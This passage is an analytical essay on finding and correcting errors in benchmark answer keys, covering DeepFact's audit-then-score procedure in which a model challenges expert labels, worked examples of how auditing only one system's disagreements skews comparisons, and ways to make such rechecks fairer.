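Epoch AI's 2024 announcement doesn't give the size of its subsample, but a small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low figure. Suppose the subsample had only 20 problems, one of them faulty. If a third of all problems had errors the reviewers could notice, they would find one or none in a sample of 20 only about 3 times in 1,000. It is much more likely that the reviewers missed faults, that they defined faults more narrowly, or that the later problems were worse.

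If the benchmark and the definition had stayed the same, the reviewers would have had to miss about six of every seven fatal errors. A miss rate that high may be plausible, because reading through a solution is very different from checking a problem that takes hours or days to solve. A bigger sample doesn't lower the miss rate, but a team can estimate it by planting errors in the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

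### Challenging the key before scoring

Most rechecks are one-off projects that begin after people have complained. *DeepFact* makes them a routine part of evaluation, in a procedure called *audit-then-score*:

1. Experts label every item and, where possible, record their reasons. This is the starting version of the key.
2. A model, the *challenger*, labels the same items. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own label with evidence.
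3. An expert compares the two sets of reasons and accepts the challenge only if the challenger's are stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new, numbered version of the key.
5. The evaluators score models against the new version and publish its number with the scores.

The researchers applied the method to reports that AI agents had written after searching the scientific literature. Each item was a sentence from a report, and the label recorded whether the literature supported it. PhD students checked reports on questions in their own specialty, chosen from subjects they had published on. The researchers considered using several experts per claim, but found in a pilot that anyone from even a slightly different field tended to defer to the main expert, which would have raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

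In the test, 143 claims with known answers were hidden among the 621. The experts initially labelled 60.8% of these correctly. They then judged challenges from three increasingly capable agents, and accuracy rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, then 90.9%.

| | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% |
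| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the initial labelling. Disputes became rarer and quicker to settle, and the average claim in the last two audits took less than a third of the original time. The experts knew the reports by then, so a newcomer would probably be slower. A team with less time could audit a random half of the disputes in each round, which the researchers estimate would still have raised accuracy to 85.3%.

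The experts' 60.8% accuracy on the 143 known-answer claims may understate their accuracy on ordinary claims. The researchers had altered 120 of the known-answer claims to make them false, so labeling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported. If the experts' only mistakes were missed planted errors, they caught 53% of those errors, and at that rate their labels on ordinary claims would have been about 87% accurate. By the same calculation, accuracy after the last audit would have been about 97%.

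A less favourable reading is that models prone to doubting claims may have persuaded the experts to reject some good ones. With only 23 genuine claims in the set, this would hardly have shown up in the results. The study also had no group of experts who rechecked their labels without a model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the challenges and how much from the extra time.

### What happened when the expert and the model disagreed

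*DeepFact* also breaks down the known-answer claims by whether the expert, the agent and the expert's final label were right. The percentages add up to a final accuracy of about 80%, so they seem to describe the first audit. Converted to numbers of claims, they are:

| Expert's first label | Agent's label | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
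| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 80% of the correct challenges and rejected 83% of the incorrect ones. They ended up more accurate than they had been alone (61%) and than the agent (73%). In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, non-experts who questioned a model did no better than if they had copied its answers. Knowing the field probably helps people tell a correct challenge from an incorrect one, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

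The last row is more worrying because nobody corrected the mistakes that the expert and the agent shared. The experts weren't at fault, since the agent agreed with them and raised no challenge. Better agents can find some of these errors later. Only 13 known-answer claims were still wrong after the third audit, so at least 3 of the 16 had been corrected.

The other danger is that an audit can make a good key worse. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 answers in a key are right, and the challenger is right 80% of the time on two-option questions. If experts respond to challenges as they did in this study, they will correct 32 of the 50 wrong answers. But the challenger will also dispute 190 right answers, and the experts will wrongly change about 33 of those, leaving the key very slightly worse overall.

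With a challenger that is right 95% of the time, the experts would correct 38 keys and introduce errors into about 8 others. Auditing therefore makes sense only when the challenger is more accurate than the key, which *DeepFact* plans to test by comparing the two on claims with known answers. It also plans to let AI agents judge most future challenges, with experts returning once the agents have changed more than about 5% of the labels. That threshold limits how far the key can drift towards the agents' habits before a person notices, but it doesn't guarantee that the first 5% of changes are right.

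### Who gains when people check only disagreements

Suppose two systems, X and Y, answer 1,000 two-option questions, and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. Each system correctly answers 60 of those 100 questions and 90% of the other 900, so its true accuracy is 87%. The two systems' mistakes are independent. Experts then audit every question on which X disagrees with the key, and they always reach the right verdict.

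| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Score on the original key | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Score after auditing X's disagreements | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| Score after auditing both systems' disagreements | 88.6% | 88.6% |

The audit corrects 60 of the key's 100 errors but turns a tie between X and Y into a lead of nearly five points for X. On the 40 questions where the key is still wrong, X gets credit for making the same mistake as the key, while Y is marked wrong on the 24 it answered correctly.

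This is the main objection to audit-then-score, and I think it is correct for labels with few options. *DeepFact*'s tests on other benchmarks illustrate it. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its checking agent matched the key on 159 of 188 items, or 84.6%. *DeepFact* re-examined only the other 29 and raised the estimate to 94.7%. Since nobody looked for mistakes among the 159, the estimate could only go up. If 8 of those 159 labels were wrong, the agent's accuracy would be about 90%. The revised figure also counts the agent as correct on 12 items where the published evidence didn't support the key, although a badly supported key doesn't prove that the agent was right.

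The objection is weaker when answers are long numbers or formulas, because two people who make different mistakes will hardly ever get the same result. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were at first marked wrong, until the team found that the errors were in the human solutions. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so a few uncorrected keys would have noticeably lowered the model's score.

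Checking only the answers marked wrong was a reasonable use of the physicists' time here. It would have missed a wrong answer in the key that matched a wrong solution, but only if the model and the physicist had made the same mistake or equivalent ones. This does happen when both rely on the same faulty source. FutureHouse found a possible source for the one-hour answer about ampules in a misleading slide online, and found that AI research tools often repeat the answer after reading that slide, so a tool that did this would have confirmed the wrong answer if used to check the key.

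### Making the recheck fairer

Using several challengers reduces the advantage any one of them gets. In the example with X and Y, auditing both systems' disagreements restores the tie and leaves only 16 wrong keys. The challengers should be as unrelated as possible, since models that make the same mistakes leave more errors in the key. Ideally, they should also differ from the systems the team wants to compare.

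Those 16 errors are hidden among about 745 questions on which both systems agree with the key. Auditing a random sample of these agreements, as the Thai eye study did, would give an estimate of how many errors there are. A sample of 100 would contain about two. In *DeepFact*'s first audit, where 16 of the 80 agreed known-answer claims were wrong, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have included at least one wrong claim.

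Including an error in the audit sample doesn't help if the reviewer misses it again, so someone other than the original expert should do the audit if possible. If nobody else is available, the expert could at least relabel the items without seeing the original labels and look for evidence from a different kind of source.

Experts who judge a challenge should also not know which explanation came from the model. If they know, they may defend their own label out of pride or accept the model's because of its reputation, and confirmation bias can strengthen either tendency. On SciFact, *DeepFact* gave experts both explanations without saying where they came from. The experts could not settle 7 of the 17 disputes, and they preferred the model's explanation in only 4 of the other 10.

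On another benchmark, ExpertQA, experts relabelled 30 disputed claims without seeing the original label or the agent's, and agreed with the agent on 28. The original labels may have been wrong, but the experts were also allowed to use search engines and language models. Hiding the agent's answer does little to make a review independent if the reviewer can consult a similar model.
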